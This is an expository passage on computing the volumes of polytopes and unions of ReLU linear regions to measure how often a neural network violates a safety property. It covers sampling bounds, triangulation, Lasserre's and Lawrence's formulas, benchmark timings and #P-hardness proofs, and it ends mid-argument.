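# Volume Computation of Polytopes and Unions of Linear Regions

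## Polytopes, linear regions and the volume of violating inputs

A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a polygon in the plane, a cube or pyramid in space, or one of their counterparts in higher dimensions. Computing its volume is an old problem in geometry. Computer scientists have also studied it since the 1980s, because the work needed to compute the volume with exact formulas grows very rapidly with the dimension, while randomized algorithms can approximate it closely without that growth.

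Computing the volume of polytopes has a newer use in checking neural networks. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), one of the most common designs, divides its input space into polytopes and applies a single linear formula on each. If a safety rule is a linear condition on the network's output, such as a limit on a steering command, the inputs that break the rule form a finite collection of polytopes. Their total volume measures how much of the input space is unsafe.

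### Polytopes and their volume

In n-dimensional space, a linear inequality a·x ≤ b holds on one side of a hyperplane, which is a line when n = 2 and a plane when n = 3. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many such inequalities, and a polytope is a bounded polyhedron. An H-polytope is described by its inequalities, usually written Ax ≤ b with one row per inequality. A V-polytope is described by its corners, or vertices, and consists of all weighted averages of them.

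Every polytope can be described by inequalities or by vertices, but one description can be exponentially longer than the other. The cube [0,1]ⁿ needs 2n inequalities and has 2ⁿ vertices, so at n = 30 it has 60 inequalities and more than a billion vertices. The cross-polytope, the set where |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1, has 2n vertices but needs 2ⁿ inequalities. Any claim about the complexity of computing a volume therefore has to specify which description is the input.

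Polytopes are convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points of a polytope lies within it. Much of the theory of volume applies to all convex bodies, which are closed, bounded, convex sets with a non-empty interior. These include balls and ellipsoids.

Volume here means length when n = 1, area when n = 2, and so on. Two of its properties matter most for neural networks. First, a flat set, one that lies inside a hyperplane, has volume zero. Second, when sets overlap only in a set of volume zero, the volume of their union is the sum of their volumes.

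### ReLU networks and linear regions

A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a pre-activation s, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(s) = max(0, s). The neuron is active if s is positive and inactive otherwise. The output layer usually has no ReLU. The activation pattern of an input specifies which neurons are active for that input.

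The inputs x that produce a given activation pattern satisfy one linear inequality for each neuron. In the first layer, this is because the pre-activations are affine functions of x, meaning linear plus a constant. An active neuron passes its sum on unchanged and an inactive one passes on zero, so for a fixed pattern the first layer's outputs are also affine in x. This makes the second layer's pre-activations affine in x, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes each layer as z⁽ⁱ⁾ = D⁽ⁱ⁾(W⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾), where W⁽ⁱ⁾ and b⁽ⁱ⁾ hold the weights and constants and D⁽ⁱ⁾ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Multiplying out the layers gives a single affine function y = Ax + c.

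The inputs with a given pattern thus satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, and within a bounded range of inputs they form a polytope, called a linear region. A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ linear regions, but usually far fewer, because the inequalities for many patterns contradict each other.

The term "linear region" has no single agreed definition. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) collect six definitions that are not equivalent, and show a network of six neurons that has seven regions by one definition, five by another and three by several more. The definitions differ in whether they count lower-dimensional slivers and whether they merge neighbouring regions with the same affine function. These differences do not affect volume computation, because slivers have zero volume and merging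 neighbours leaves the total unchanged. It is therefore convenient to keep one region per activation pattern and ignore the slivers, as *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) does by excluding patterns that occur only on lower-dimensional cells.

### The violating set is a union of polytopes

A safety property specifies an input region, typically a box, and a condition that the network's output must meet everywhere in it. The violating set contains the inputs in that region whose outputs break the condition. Inside one linear region the output is Ax + c, so a linear inequality on the output becomes a linear inequality on x. Adding it to the inequalities that describe the linear region gives a smaller polytope. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) does this for controllers that pick the action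 with the highest score, adding the inequalities under which one action's score exceeds all the others.

A rule may require the output to satisfy several inequalities. If there are two, an input violates the rule when it breaks either one. The polytopes for the two kinds of violation can overlap within a linear region, so adding their volumes can count some inputs twice. One remedy is to add the volume of inputs that break the first inequality to the volume of those that satisfy the first but break the second.

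Polytopes from different linear regions never overlap in this way. Each input has exactly one activation pattern, so the sets of inputs with different patterns are disjoint and together fill the whole space. Replacing strict inequalities by non-strict ones, to obtain closed polytopes, adds only boundary points. Gokavarapu proves what these boundaries look like, working in the larger space that records every neuron's value alongside the input: two patterns can hold together only where each neuron on which they differ has a pre-activation of exactly zero. In the input space that condition describes a piece of a hyperplane, with volume zero. (The exception is a neuron whose pre-activation vanishes throughout a region, and there the convention that zero counts as inactive leaves just one pattern.)

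The volume of the violating set is therefore the sum of the volumes of the violating part of each linear region. Dividing this sum by the volume of the input region gives the violation rate.

### A worked example

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ in the unit square, two hidden neurons

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and the output y = h₁ + h₂. A violation occurs when y exceeds 1/2.

The neuron h₁ switches between off and on at the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and h₂ does so at the other diagonal, x₁ + x₂ = 1. The two lines divide the square into four triangles, each with area 1/4, and each of the 2² activation patterns occurs in one of them.

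| h₁, h₂ | Linear region (corners) | y | Violating part (corners) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active, active | (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 2x₁ − 1 | (3/4, 1/4), (1, 0), (1, 1), (3/4, 3/4) | 3/16 |
| active, inactive | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) | x₁ − x₂ | (1/2, 0), (1, 0), (3/4, 1/4) | 1/16 |
| inactive, active | (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (1/2, 1), (3/4, 3/4), (1, 1) | 1/16 |
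| inactive, inactive | (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) | 0 | none | 0 |

In the right-hand triangle, where both neurons are active, the condition 2x₁ − 1 > 1/2 means x₁ > 3/4. This removes a half-size copy of the triangle, with area 1/16, and leaves 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16. In the bottom triangle the condition is x₁ − x₂ > 1/2, which leaves a triangle with base 1/2, height 1/4 and area 1/16. The violating part of the top triangle is its mirror image. The square has area 1, so the violation rate is 3/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 0 = 5/16, or 31.25%.

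The three violating pieces touch along two segments, from (3/4, 1/4) to (1, 0) and from (3/4, 3/4) to (1, 1), which have no area. Their union is not convex, because the points (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1) both give y = 0.6 and violate the property, while their midpoint (0.6, 0.5) gives y = 0.2 and satisfies it. The smallest convex set containing the union is the right half of the square, with area 1/2, so treating the violating set as convex would overstate the rate by more than half.

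If the threshold is any t between 0 and 1 instead of 1/2, the pieces change size but the method stays the same, and the rate is (1 − t)(3 − t)/4.

### Why measure the violations

Most verification tools either confirm that a property holds for every input in a region or return an input that violates it. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, argue that a counterexample alone gives too little information, because one network may violate the property on a tiny part of the region and another on almost all of it. They define the violation rate as the number of violating points divided by the total number of points, on a grid as fine as the machine's number format allows. This ratio is close to the ratio of volumes even on a coarse grid. With steps of 0.01, the example above has 3,175 violating points out of 10,201, or 31.1%.

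The same need for a measure arises with real networks. ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft and a standard test case for verifiers, consists of 45 networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. In *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) computed violation rates of 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.2% for three of these networks that all fail the same property. A yes-or-no verifier would return the same answer for all three, though the highest rate is nearly fifteen times the lowest.

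The violation rate is also the probability that an input drawn uniformly from the region violates the property. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, treat the more general problem in which inputs need not be uniformly distributed. Inputs are rarely uniform when a system is in use, so the violation rate does not in general predict how often the system will fail.

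### Hard problems and good approximations

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning at most some fixed power of the size of the input. For many problems, checking a proposed solution is fast but finding one seems to be slow, and counting all the solutions is harder still. A problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard") if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast way to count the solutions to any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Hardly anyone expects a #P-hard problem to have a fast algorithm. Computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard, and Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved that counting violating inputs is too.

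A volume that is hard to compute exactly may still be easy to approximate. An (ε, δ)-approximation is an estimate that lies within a factor 1 ± ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the estimate is within 10% of the true volume in at least 99 runs out of 100, on average. A fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme, or FPRAS, is an algorithm that produces such an estimate for any ε and δ in time polynomial in the input size, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Because of the logarithm, higher confidence takes little extra computation. For example, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 only triples log(1/δ).

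Many volume algorithms access the body only through a membership oracle, a subroutine that returns whether a given point lies inside. The oracle checks the inequalities for an H-polytope, and for a violating set it runs the network and checks the output, which is easy even when the network is huge. But these algorithms also require the body to be convex, and a violating set generally is not, which is why the division into linear regions is important.

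### Sampling as the baseline

The simplest estimate of a violation rate ignores geometry altogether. Draw m points uniformly from the input region, run the network on each, and report the share p̂ that violates the property. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far p̂ can stray from the true rate p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives m = ln(2/δ)/(2t²). For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, that is ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500 samples. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so the same number of samples is enough for the two-input example and for an image classifier with a hundred thousand inputs.

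Precision requires more samples, because halving t quadruples m. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) consider deciding whether a rate is below 0.1 with a tolerance of 0.001 and a 1% chance of error. They calculate that this takes more than 55 million samples, or over 1,083 hours of GPU time for a 152-layer image network. The number is this high partly because their calculation uses a loose constant, and Hoeffding's inequality reduces it to about 10.6 million. They propose a series of tests that needs fewer samples when the true rate is far from the threshold.

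All these figures concern additive error, a fixed distance between estimate and truth. For a rare failure it is the wrong measure. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero is comfortably within 0.01 of it, and so is an estimate of one in two hundred. What matters then is relative error, the kind that an (ε, δ)-approximation controls, and here the relevant tool is the Chernoff bound:

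P(|p̂ − p| ≥ εp) ≤ 2 exp(−mpε²/3).

Solving for m gives 3 ln(2/δ)/(pε²). A relative error of 10% at a rate of one in a million, again at 99% confidence, takes about 1.6 billion samples. Those samples would contain roughly 1,600 violations, and the number of violations seen determines the relative precision.

Uniform sampling is also not an FPRAS, because of the factor 1/p. A cube with half the side length of the input region fills 2⁻ⁿ of it, which at n = 100 is less than one part in 10³⁰. Lecture notes from the University of Washington make the same point about counting the solutions of a logical formula, where sampling works if the solutions are at most polynomially rarer than the candidates but fails if they are exponentially rarer.

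Sampling sometimes finds no violations. If the violation rate is p, the chance that m samples are all clean is (1 − p)ᵐ. When p is one in a million, this chance falls to 1% at about 4.6 million samples. After that many clean samples, we can say with 99% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, but no number of clean samples can show that it is zero.

Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli ran into this with a small network of three inputs. One million random samples turned up no violation, but formal verification then measured a violation rate of 0.00012%. At that rate, a million samples contain 1.2 violations on average and none about 30% of the time, so the result is unsurprising, although they present it as a failure of sampling. A million samples without a violation support only the claim that the rate is below 4.6 in a million, which was true here. It would be a mistake to report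 the estimate of 0% without that margin. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) adapts a sampler designed for rare events to neural networks, but it too gives only statistical evidence when it finds no violation.

### What geometry can add

At moderate violation rates, it is hard to find a faster method than uniform sampling, so a geometric method needs some advantage other than speed. For the 300-neuron ACAS Xu network with a violation rate of 0.15%, about 1.1 million runs would estimate the rate to within 10% at 99% confidence. The exact computation took 12 hours and 21 minutes on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

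It can offer certainty. Boetius and colleagues distinguish sound methods, whose bounds always hold, from "probably sound" ones, whose bounds hold with a chosen probability, and they prefer sound methods where mistakes would have serious consequences. The sound bounds come from the same additivity that gave 5/16 in the example. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) search for boxes of inputs that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe and that meet at most along their faces. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a guaranteed minimum for the probability of failure, and the total for the safe boxes is a guaranteed minimum for the probability of safety. The gap between the resulting lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure is the probability of the inputs that remain undecided.

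A tiny rate does not by itself make the computation harder, because the area of a small triangle takes no more arithmetic than the area of a large one. If the threshold in the worked example is raised from 1/2 to 0.999998, the formula (1 − t)(3 − t)/4 gives a rate of almost exactly one in a million. The computation still involves only three areas, while sampling would need the 1.6 billion points to come within 10%.

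A list of polytopes also shows where the violations lie. In the example, they fill the whole strip x₁ > 3/4 and two small triangles to the left of it, so an engineer could block the strip with a single comparison. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues propose similar uses, such as a shield that overrides the network on inputs known to be unsafe, or further training on the violating inputs. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies the training idea to networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems. Its training loop lists unsafe regions up to a stated coverage, for instance 95%, and uses them to reduce the number of rounds of verification and retraining.

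## Exact volume by triangulation and signed decomposition

In the worked example, every violating piece was a triangle or a triangle with one corner cut off, so one line of arithmetic gave its area. Exact methods for higher dimensions similarly use simplices, the counterparts of triangles. Triangulation methods cut the polytope into simplices and add up their volumes. Signed decomposition methods also use simplices that extend outside the polytope, and subtract the excess volume.

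A simplex in n dimensions has n + 1 vertices v₀, …, vₙ that do not all lie in one hyperplane. Its volume is

|det(v₁ − v₀, …, vₙ − v₀)| / n!

The determinant gives the volume of the slanted box spanned by the n edges that leave v₀, and the simplex fills 1/n! of that box. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the determinant is 1 and the area is 1/2. A determinant takes about n³ arithmetic operations, so the volume of a single simplex is quick to compute even in hundreds of dimensions, but a polytope can need a very large number of simplices.

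### Triangulation from the vertices

A triangulation divides a polytope into simplices that overlap only along their boundaries. *Two Algorithms for Determining Volumes of Convex Polyhedra* (Cohen and Hickey, 1979) gives a method that starts from the vertices and a list of which vertices lie on each facet. The facets of an n-dimensional polytope are its flat sides of dimension n − 1.

1. Choose a vertex v of the polytope.
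2. Find the facets that do not contain v. The pyramids that join v to these facets fill the polytope without overlapping.
3. Treat each of these facets as a polytope of one dimension less, choose a vertex in it, and repeat.
4. Stop at the edges. The vertices chosen on the way down, with the two ends of the edge, form one simplex.

In a three-dimensional cube, three square faces lie opposite the chosen corner. Each splits into two triangles, which gives six tetrahedra, each with 1/6 of the cube's volume. An n-cube has n facets opposite any corner, so the method produces n! simplices, which is 3.6 million for n = 10 and 87 billion for n = 14. The cross-polytope needs far fewer simplices. Its facets are already simplices and half of them do not contain the chosen vertex, so 2ⁿ⁻¹ simplices are enough. In nine dimensions that is 256, compared with 362,880 for the cube.

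Von Hohenbalken's method also sums over a triangulation of the polytope. A boundary triangulation instead divides only the facets into simplices and joins each one to an interior point. A Delaunay triangulation needs only the vertices. The program Qhull computes it by lifting each vertex x to the point (x, |x|²) on a paraboloid one dimension up, finding the convex hull of the lifted points, and projecting the lower side of that hull back down.

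### Lasserre's recursion over facets

Lasserre's method of 1983 needs only the inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. If every bᵢ doubles, the polytope doubles in size and its volume grows by 2ⁿ, so the volume is a homogeneous function of b of degree n. Lasserre's page *Volume and Integration* gives Euler's identity for such functions as the basis of the method. The identity equates n times the volume with the sum of bᵢ times the rate at which the volume grows as bᵢ increases. Pushing a facet Fᵢ outwards adds a thin slab over it, so that rate is the facet's (n − 1)-dimensional volume divided by the length of aᵢ. Hence

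vol(P) = (1/n) Σᵢ (bᵢ/‖aᵢ‖) · volₙ₋₁(Fᵢ).

The factor bᵢ/‖aᵢ‖ is the signed distance from the origin to the facet's hyperplane, so the formula adds up the volumes of pyramids with their tips at the origin. If the origin lies outside the polytope, some of these distances are negative, and the formula subtracts the corresponding volumes. In the triangle above, two sides pass through the origin and contribute nothing. The third has length √2 and lies at distance 1/√2 from the origin, so the area is (1/2)(1/√2)(√2) = 1/2.

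To find the volume of a facet, the method uses the equation aᵢ·x = bᵢ to eliminate one variable. If the original polytope has m inequalities in n variables, this leaves a polytope with at most m − 1 inequalities in n − 1 variables. The recursion ends at one dimension, where the polytope is an interval. There are up to m facets at the first level, up to m − 1 for each of those at the next, and so on, so the work grows roughly as mⁿ.

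Much of the recursion's work is repeated, because it reaches the same face by fixing the same inequalities in different orders. Storing the volume of each face avoids this but takes more memory. The running time can still be exponential, since an n-cube has 3ⁿ faces, including the cube itself. Lasserre and Zeron's *A new algorithm for the volume of a convex polytope* instead uses Laplace transforms and takes about nᵐ operations, where m is the number of inequalities other than x ≥ 0. This is better when there are many variables and few of these inequalities.

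### Lawrence's signed formula

*Polytope Volume Computation* (Lawrence, 1989; published in a journal in 1991) gives a volume formula that avoids both triangulation and recursion. The formula applies to simple polytopes, which are n-dimensional polytopes in which every vertex lies on exactly n facets. Cubes are simple, but cross-polytopes of dimension three or more are not.

Choose a vector c such that c·x changes along every edge of the polytope. For each vertex v, let A_v be the n × n matrix whose rows are the vectors aᵢ of the n inequalities that hold with equality at v, and solve A_vᵀγ = c for the numbers γ₁, …, γₙ. Then

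vol(P) = Σ_v (c·v)ⁿ / (n! · |det A_v| · γ₁γ₂⋯γₙ).

For the triangle, the inequalities are −x₁ ≤ 0, −x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Every determinant has absolute value 1, and with c = (2, 1) the terms are as follows.

| Vertex v | c·v | Rows of A_v | γ₁, γ₂ | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | −2, −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | (0, −1), (1, 1) | 1, 2 | 4/(2·2) = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (−1, 0), (1, 1) | −1, 1 | 1/(2·(−1)) = −1/2 |

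They add up to 1/2. The choice c = (1, 1) would fail because c·x is constant along the sloping edge, which makes one of the γ's zero.

The minus sign comes from reversing edges in the proof. Lawrence extends the edges at each vertex to form an infinite cone, reversing every edge along which c·x decreases. The cone counts as positive if the number of reversed edges is even and as negative if it is odd. Lawrence derives from Gram's relation, a classical identity about the faces of a polytope, that these signed cones cancel everywhere outside P and leave exactly one copy of P. Cutting them off at c·x ≤ t, for some large t, turns each cone into a simplex.

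For the triangle, take t = 2. The cone at (0, 0) becomes the triangle (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2), with area 1. The cone at (0, 1) has one reversed edge and becomes the triangle (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0), with area 1/2, counted negatively. The cone at (1, 0) has its apex on the cut and contributes nothing, so the total is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For larger t the three contributions are t²/4, −(t − 1)²/2 and (t − 2)²/4, which always sum to 1/2. A polynomial that is constant for large t is constant everywhere, so setting t = 0 gives the terms in the table.

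Each vertex requires computing one determinant and solving one system of linear equations, so the exponential running time comes from the number of vertices, which is 2ⁿ for the cube. If the polytope is not simple, shifting the inequalities slightly makes it simple, but splits each vertex that lies on many facets into many vertices. In a cross-polytope, for example, every vertex lies on 2ⁿ⁻¹ facets.

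### Large terms that cancel

Lawrence warned that the terms can be far larger than the volume. For the unit cube with c = (1, …, 1), a vertex with k coordinates equal to 1 contributes kⁿ/n!, with a plus sign if n − k is even and a minus sign if it is odd. In 20 dimensions, the vertices with 16 ones together contribute about 2.4 billion, while the full sum is 1. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so the cancellation loses nine or ten. In 30 dimensions, the vertices with 24 ones contribute about 570 trillion, which leaves one reliable digit at best.

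*Polytope volume in Normaliz* (Bruns, 2021) gives an example from the study of voting, where the terms easily reach 10¹⁰⁰. The polytope compares four voting schemes and has a volume of about 1.26 × 10⁻²⁵. A floating-point version of Lawrence's formula returned 9.29 × 10⁻⁸, more than 10¹⁷ times the correct value, with no sign of an error.

Exact fractions remove the rounding error, but the number of digits in the exact volume can grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. Bruns found that adding the fractions one after another could take 99% of the running time or produce numerators and denominators that fill gigabytes. Normaliz, the program Bruns describes, therefore adds them in small groups. In extreme cases, it computes each simplex's volume exactly and truncates it to 100 decimal places, which keeps the total error below 10⁻⁸⁹ even with 40 billion simplices.

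### The benchmark of 2000

Büeler, Enge and Fukuda experimentally compared these methods in *Exact Volume Computation for Polytopes* (2000), using their program Vinci. They also introduced HOT, a hybrid that splits faces into pyramids as Cohen and Hickey do and stores the volumes for reuse. *[Re] Volume computation for polytopes* (Enge, 2020) reprints the timings, which cover 20 polytopes in 8 to 15 dimensions on a 1990s workstation. The table gives some of these timings in seconds, with a dash where the computation was infeasible.

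| Polytope | Dimension | Facets | Vertices | Cohen–Hickey | HOT | Lawrence | Lasserre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 14 | 28 | 16,384 | – | 3,300 | 13 | 10 |
| Random inequalities | 10 | 25 | 7,724 | 34,000 | 390 | 15 | 600 |
| Metric polytope | 15 | 59 | 177 | 25 | 12 | – | 6,900 |
| Random vertices | 10 | 177 | 14 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Cross-polytope | 9 | 512 | 18 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 2,700 |

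The signed methods of Lawrence and Lasserre were faster on near-simple polytopes, where most vertices lie on only about n facets, as in the cube. Triangulation was faster on near-simplicial ones, where most facets are simplices or close to it, as in the cross-polytope. *Is there any efficient algorithm to compute the volume* (Fukuda, 2004), an FAQ page by a coauthor of the study, reverses this result. The study's timings confirm the version given here, since triangulation was thousands of times faster than Lasserre's method on the nine-dimensional cross-polytope.

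HOT was rarely the fastest by much, but it was the only method to finish on all 20 polytopes. It needs both the vertices and the inequalities, as do Cohen and Hickey's method and this version of Lawrence's. The timings exclude the work of finding whichever is missing, which can take longer than computing the volume. For the polytope with 25 random inequalities, Lawrence's formula took 15 seconds once the vertices were known, and finding the vertices took another 380 seconds.

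Enge reran the old code on a laptop in 2020. Most computations were around a hundred times faster, with a range of 37 to 450, and the ranking of the methods was unchanged. Enge concluded that it was still "not possible to go much further". The original timings suggest why, since Lasserre's method took half a second on the 10-dimensional cube and ten seconds on the 14-dimensional one, roughly doubling with each added dimension. At that rate, a computer a hundred times faster could handle about six more dimensions in the same time.

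### What exact software can handle

Vinci's latest release, 1.0.5, dates from 2003 and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect its results. In *Practical volume computation of structured convex bodies* (2018), its default method failed above 31 dimensions on a simplex cut by two pairs of parallel hyperplanes. Tests in *Software for Exact Integration of Polynomials over Polyhedra* (2011) also traced wrong and even negative volumes to a bug in Vinci's signed decomposition, though Vinci's HOT method was usually accurate. Those tests were part of the work on LattE, which computes volumes exactly.

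Normaliz also works with exact fractions, and its choice of method follows the pattern of the 2000 benchmark. Bruns recommends triangulation for polytopes with few vertices, Lawrence's formula for those with very few facets, and a recursion similar to HOT when the two numbers are comparable. On a server running 32 threads, Lawrence's formula took just over an hour for a 28-dimensional cube and triangulation took 42 minutes for a 28-dimensional cross-polytope. They used 127 and 194 gigabytes of memory. (The volume of a cube is no mystery, and Normaliz normally recognises the shape and answers in a hundredth of a second. The test switched this shortcut off.)

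Much higher dimensions are possible if the polytope is close to a simplex. In *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (2021), Bruns and Ichim computed the probabilities of voting paradoxes as exact volumes in 119 dimensions. Earlier work had stopped at four-candidate elections, which require 23 dimensions. A simplex in 119 dimensions has 120 facets, and the election polytopes have only a few more. A polytope with 124 facets took 70 seconds, while one with 128 took more than five days of preparation on the server and then up to nine hours on a computer cluster. The number of facets beyond the minimum therefore affects the computation time as much as the dimension does.

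Without such luck, the limits are much lower. The Birkhoff polytope of order k, which has dimension (k − 1)², consists of the k × k matrices with non-negative entries whose rows and columns all sum to 1. Normaliz needed 18 hours for k = 8, in 49 dimensions. Beck and Pixton hold the record, k = 10 in 81 dimensions, with a method specific to these polytopes. Their computation took nearly 17 years of computing time, scaled to a one-gigahertz processor, according to *A lattice path model for the volume of the Monge polytope* (2026). *On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* (2026) gives exact volumes only for small metric polytopes, and randomized estimates for the rest.

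### Fixed dimension

Computing exact volume is #P-hard in general, but Gritzmann and Klee, in *Computational Convexity*, list cases that take only polynomial time, including near-simple polytopes given by their vertices and near-simplicial polytopes given by their inequalities. Both cases fit the benchmark, but they are of limited help because the input can be exponentially large in the dimension. A cube qualifies only if the input lists its 2ⁿ vertices, and a cross-polytope only if it lists its 2ⁿ inequalities.

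The more useful case is a fixed dimension n, where exact volume can be computed in polynomial time from either description. An algorithm can list the vertices and faces, triangulate the polytope, and add up the volumes of the simplices. Each step takes time polynomial in the number of inequalities m, but the exponent grows with n. *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* (2026) uses exact volumes in a search algorithm, where computing the volume is the only part of each search step that takes time exponential in the dimension.

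Gritzmann and Klee also give the maximum number of vertices for each n and m. A linear region of the ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, is defined by at most 310 inequalities, one for each ReLU and ten for the sides of the input box. It therefore has at most 93,942 vertices, and doubling the number of inequalities would roughly quadruple that limit. With 50 inputs instead of five, 310 inequalities could produce more than 10³⁵ vertices.

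## Why exact volume is hard

Every exact method takes exponential time on some family of polytopes as the dimension grows. Two lines of work from the 1980s showed that the difficulty lies in the problem and not just in the methods. The first showed that if a deterministic algorithm can learn about a convex body only through a membership oracle, it cannot even approximate the volume well with polynomially many queries, however much it computes between them. The second showed that computing the exact volume of an explicit polytope, given by its inequalities or vertices, is #P-hard. The #P-hardness proofs leave open whether a deterministic algorithm can approximate that volume in polynomial time.

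### Limits of a membership oracle

In 1986 György Elekes proved that if m points lie in the n-dimensional unit ball, their convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains them) fills at most m/2ⁿ of the ball. The proof covers the hull with m smaller balls, one for each point xᵢ, whose diameter is the segment from the centre to xᵢ. Each has radius at most 1/2, so it has at most 1/2ⁿ of the unit ball's volume. A point y lies in the ball for xᵢ exactly when y·xᵢ ≥ |y|². If y is in the hull, it is a weighted average of the xᵢ, so the same weighted average of the numbers y·xᵢ equals |y|². At least one of these numbers is therefore at least |y|², which means y lies in one of the smaller balls.

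Suppose a deterministic algorithm makes a million queries about the unit ball in 50 dimensions. Let C be the hull of the queried points that lie in the ball. Every query has the same answer for C as for the ball, so the algorithm would make the same queries about C and return the same number. But C has at most 10⁶/2⁵⁰ of the ball's volume, which is less than a billionth. If the algorithm returns the correct volume for the ball, its answer for C is therefore too large by a factor of more than 10⁹. Returning the geometric mean of the two volumes minimizes the worst-case error factor, but that factor is still more than 33,000.

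This argument requires no unproved assumption about computation, but it does require the algorithm to be deterministic, because C is built from the queries of one particular run. An algorithm that draws fresh random points from the ball would find almost all of them outside C.

Elekes's bound means that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep its upper and lower estimates of the volume within a factor of 1.999ⁿ of each other. Bárány and Füredi (1987), in *Computing the Volume is Difficult*, raised this factor to (cn/log n)ⁿ for a constant c, so the factor per dimension grows with the dimension. They also allowed a stronger oracle that, for a query x, returns the two points where the line through x and the centre leaves the body, and a hyperplane that touches the body at each point.

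They again run the algorithm on the ball, but now compare the ball with two other bodies: C, the hull of the boundary points that the oracle returned, and C*, the region that the touching hyperplanes enclose. The oracle's answers for the ball are also valid for both bodies, so the upper estimate must be at least vol(C*) and the lower estimate at most vol(C). C is tiny, because each of its points lies close to a flat piece spanned by only about n/(2 log m) of its m corners, and the thin layers around all these pieces have little total volume. Bourgain and Milman proved that the product of the two volumes is above c₀ⁿ/n! for another constant c₀, so C* must be large.

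This bound cannot be improved much. For bodies symmetric about the origin, an algorithm by Lovász keeps the two estimates within a factor of nⁿ of each other.

### A cube cut by one half-space

The description of an explicit polytope determines its volume, so the only difficulty is the amount of computation. *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* (Dyer and Frieze, 1988) showed that computing the volume from either the facets or the vertices is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, a standard #P-hard problem. The permanent is given by the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus.

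The simplest hard case is a cube cut by a single half-space: the points x in [0,1]ⁿ with a·x ≤ b, where the weights aᵢ are positive. Without the upper limits xᵢ ≤ 1, this set would be a simplex with volume bⁿ/(n!·a₁⋯aₙ). The part of the simplex with x₁ > 1 is a smaller simplex of the same shape, with b − a₁ in place of b, and must be subtracted. This subtracts points with both x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 1 twice, so they must be added back once, and so on. Write a(S) for the sum of the weights in a set S, and (z)₊ for z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

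vol = (1/(n!·a₁⋯aₙ)) · Σ_S (−1)^|S| · ((b − a(S))₊)ⁿ,

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets of weights, including the empty one. *Slices, Slabs, and Sections of the Unit Hypercube* derives the volume in this way, and Lawrence obtained the same formula from the signed cones at the cube's vertices.

For weights 1, 2 and 3 with b = 3, the empty set contributes 3³ = 27, the set {1} contributes −2³ = −8, and {2} contributes −1. All other terms are zero. Dividing the total of 18 by 3!·1·2·3 = 36 gives 1/2. This is correct because replacing each xᵢ by 1 − xᵢ swaps the two sides of the cut, so they have equal volume.

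### Recovering a count from volumes

We can prove that computing these volumes is #P-hard by using them to solve a #P-hard counting problem. A suitable problem is counting how many subsets of a list of positive integers add up to a given target t.

Let V(b) be the sum in the formula, which is the volume multiplied by n!·a₁⋯aₙ. Every a(S) is an integer, so no new set enters the sum as b moves from t to t + 1. On this interval V is a polynomial in b of degree at most n, and the volumes at n + 1 values of b determine it. Its coefficient of bⁿ is the number of even-sized sets with a(S) ≤ t minus the number of odd-sized ones. Subtracting the coefficient for the interval from t − 1 to t gives the same difference for only the sets whose sum is exactly t.

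The signs are still a problem. With weights 1, 2 and 3 and target 3, the sets {3} and {1, 2} both sum to 3, but one has odd size and the other even, so their terms cancel and the result is 0.

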